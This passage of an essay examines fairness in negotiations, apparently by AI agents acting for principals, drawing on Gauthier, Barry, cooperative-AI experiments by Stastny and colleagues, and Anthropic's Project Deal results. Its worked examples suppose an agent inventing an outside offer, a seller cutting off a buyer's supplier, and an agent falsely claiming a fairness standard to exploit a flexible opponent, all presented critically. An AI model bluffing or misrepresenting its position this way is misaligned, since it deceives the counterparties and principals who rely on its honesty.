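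*Morals by Agreement* also gives a practical reason for the proviso, which the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes. If you seize what I have made and then propose a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." The argument has force for a year-long supply contract, since a buyer who signed under pressure will leave or cut corners at the earliest chance, but it has little force for a one-time cash purchase, such as a keyboard.

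The proviso still leaves some people in Gauthier's starting situation with better bargaining positions than others (Gunnarsson, 2009, *From here to pre-social agreement*). Lehning objects that Gauthier lets differences in talent into the starting position without asking whether everyone would agree to that. Gauthier answers that people would have their talents even if they lived alone, so a principle that ignored talents would not be impartial towards people as they really are. He thinks Rawls's principle, under which inequalities must benefit the worst off, lets the less talented take advantage of the more talented. Lehning replies that Rawls does let productive people earn more, under public rules that benefit everyone, and that talents are worth little without other people's cooperation.

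### Deals that benefit both sides

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) opens with "the case of the noxious neighbors" and has a section on what is wrong with threat advantage. Barry objects to the idea that a deal is just because both sides gain from it. Pelligra, in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, explains the argument with a noisy neighbour who has more time and energy for a quarrel than the neighbour who wants quiet, so the second neighbour eventually gives in. Both prefer the settlement to quarrelling every day, but its terms depend on who could hold out longer. For Barry, fair principles are those that well-informed people on an equal footing could not reasonably reject.

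Pelligra adds the example of a tenant on a very low income who rents a damp, run-down flat because the alternative is living in a car or on the street. The landlord has told no lies and has not made the tenant poor, so the lease would pass an accuracy check and satisfy Gauthier's proviso. The lease fails Barry's test if tenants on an equal footing with landlords could reasonably reject a rule that lets landlords rent out damp flats.

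The strongest answer to Barry is that the tenant is still better off with the lease than with the car, and banning the lease could leave them on the street. To help the tenant, someone has to improve their alternatives or require repairs that still leave the landlord gaining from the lease. A rule can shift gains towards the weaker side only if it leaves terms that both sides would accept, and a rule-maker who doesn't know the two sides' limits will sometimes demand too much and prevent the deal. Barry's argument therefore applies more to housing policy than to what an agent should do when it has to agree a rent today.

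### Why equal prices can deserve different verdicts

In the sale, several histories lead to a price of 90. To make them comparable, suppose the invented offer is 80 instead of 90.

| What happened | Price | Price the true fallbacks imply | Seller's and buyer's true gains | Did the seller worsen the buyer's fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 80 | 80 | 20, 20 | No |
| The seller finds a real offer of 80 | 90 | 90 | 10, 10 | No |
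| The seller invents an offer of 80 | 90 | 80 | 30, 10 | No |
| The seller gets the buyer's shop to cut the buyer off | 90 | 90 | 30, 30 | Yes |
| The shop happens to sell out | 90 | 90 | 30, 30 | No |
| The marketplace fixes the price at 80 | 80 | Any | Depends on the fallbacks | No |

The seller's invented offer fails the accuracy check. The buyer could still buy from the shop for 100, so the lie did not worsen the buyer's fallback, but it gave the seller three-quarters of a surplus that the Nash bargaining solution would divide equally. A document check would expose the lie.

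The buyer's fallback passes the accuracy check even after the supplier is removed, because the buyer really would have to pay 120 elsewhere. A program that measured gains from the current fallbacks would report an equal split of 30 each. The buyer is better off even by Gauthier's comparison with the seller's absence, paying 90 instead of the 100 the shop charged. The proviso therefore has to apply to the starting position as well as the finished deal. To detect the harm, an investigator needs to know why the shop stopped supplying the buyer, which no attestation of today's prices will show.

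Gauthier also requires full compensation for harm of this kind. If the seller had to pay the buyer's extra 20 whenever the talks failed, the buyer would again pay 100 in effect, but the seller would keep only 40 of the rival's 60. The price would then be 70, so the seller would do worse than if it had left the shop alone.

If the shop happened to sell out, Gauthier has no objection to a price of 90, because the seller did nothing to the buyer. Someone who follows Barry could ask why bad luck should cost the buyer 10. A defender of 90 could reply that the item is now scarcer and that a higher price may bring more sellers to the market. That explains a higher price in general, but not why this seller should receive the extra 10.

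### Who gains when a rule ignores fallbacks

A fixed price of 80 removes the reward for bluffing and for cutting off the shop, but it also changes how much honest people get. If the seller must move out on Friday and can get only 20 elsewhere, the seller receives 20 more than under Nash's solution. If the item is worth 130 to the buyer and no other shop sells it, the buyer pays 15 less than the 95 that Nash's solution would set.

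People with strong fallbacks pay for this. A seller with a real offer of 75, for example, gets 80 instead of 87.5.

A fixed price can move money from a poorer person to a richer one, because the richer person may have the weaker fallback. For example, a rich homeowner with a deadline has a weak fallback, while a pensioner with three bids has a strong one. Whoever sets the price also has power over the split. A marketplace that earns its fees from sellers might prefer a price of 95, which would leave the buyer in the original sale a gain of 5.

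### When agents hold different standards of fairness

Two principals may both want a fair deal but disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* using a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

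| Standard | What it recommends | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Both choose B | 4, 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Both choose S | 2, 2 |
| Nash's product | A shared fair coin decides between B and S | 3, 1.5 |

All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change any outcome's score. But if one player's agent insists on the largest total and the other's insists on the best result for the worse-off player, both players get nothing. Impartiality does rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues argue, for example, that no impartial standard favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

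They then trained agents separately and had them meet. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they didn't. In one game where players collect coins on a grid, some agents classified an opponent's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it.

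Stastny and colleagues also built agents that hold a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing an opponent, such an agent checks whether the opponent is following a different standard, and if so, picks again from its list. Cooperation failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up with whatever standard a stubborn opponent insists on. An agent can exploit this by claiming to hold a standard because it benefits from it, just as it can invent an outside offer. These experiments used small learning programs that knew each other's payoffs, so they don't show how often language models would clash in this way.

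In the sale, Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's and the egalitarian one all give the same price, so agents are more likely to disagree about which fallbacks count than about which solution to use. Suppose the shop has sold out. The seller's agent counts the 120 that the buyer would now have to pay elsewhere and asks for 90. The buyer's agent reasons that luck shouldn't affect the price, so it counts the usual 100 and offers 80. Neither has misreported anything, but if both refuse to move, they lose a surplus of 60 over a price difference of 10.

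Insisting makes more sense when the seller has stopped the shop from selling to the buyer. A buyer who refuses to pay more than 80 risks having to pay 120, but a seller who expects that refusal gains nothing by cutting off the shop. A sensible mandate might therefore let the agent compromise between impartial standards while still holding firm against harm. However, the buyer's agent sees only that the shop no longer sells to its principal, and may not know whether the seller or chance is the cause.

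### Whether a satisfied principal got a fair deal

Participants in Project Deal rated Opus's deals and Haiku's deals as almost equally fair, although Haiku got worse prices. Anthropic reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. Those averages can include different items, but Haiku also got worse prices in comparisons of the same item.

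The fairness ratings are some evidence of fairness, because people know better than an economist what a deal is worth to them. But the participants didn't know which model had represented them or what limits the other side had.

A buyer who believes the seller's invented offer of 80 can work out that 90 is the midpoint and that each side gains 10, and is satisfied because the lie succeeded. The same buyer might resent paying 90 to a seller with a real offer, but that wouldn't make the price unfair. A better test would be whether the buyer still accepts the price after learning both true fallbacks, how they came about, and what a stronger agent would have got from the same position. A marketplace could supply the last of these by re-running a sample of its deals with different models, as Anthropic did, and telling its users the results.

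An advantage that comes from a better model is hard to defend, even by standards that accept unequal fallbacks. Nash's symmetry condition assumes equal bargaining skill. Gauthier imagines that an ideally rational representative bargains for each person. Lehning considers this an ad hoc exception, since Gauthier's theory lets other unequal abilities count. Two people can come close to Gauthier's condition by using the same AI model. When one of them uses a stronger model, the extra 2 or 3 dollars per item come from a difference in skill that both Nash and Gauthier exclude by assumption.
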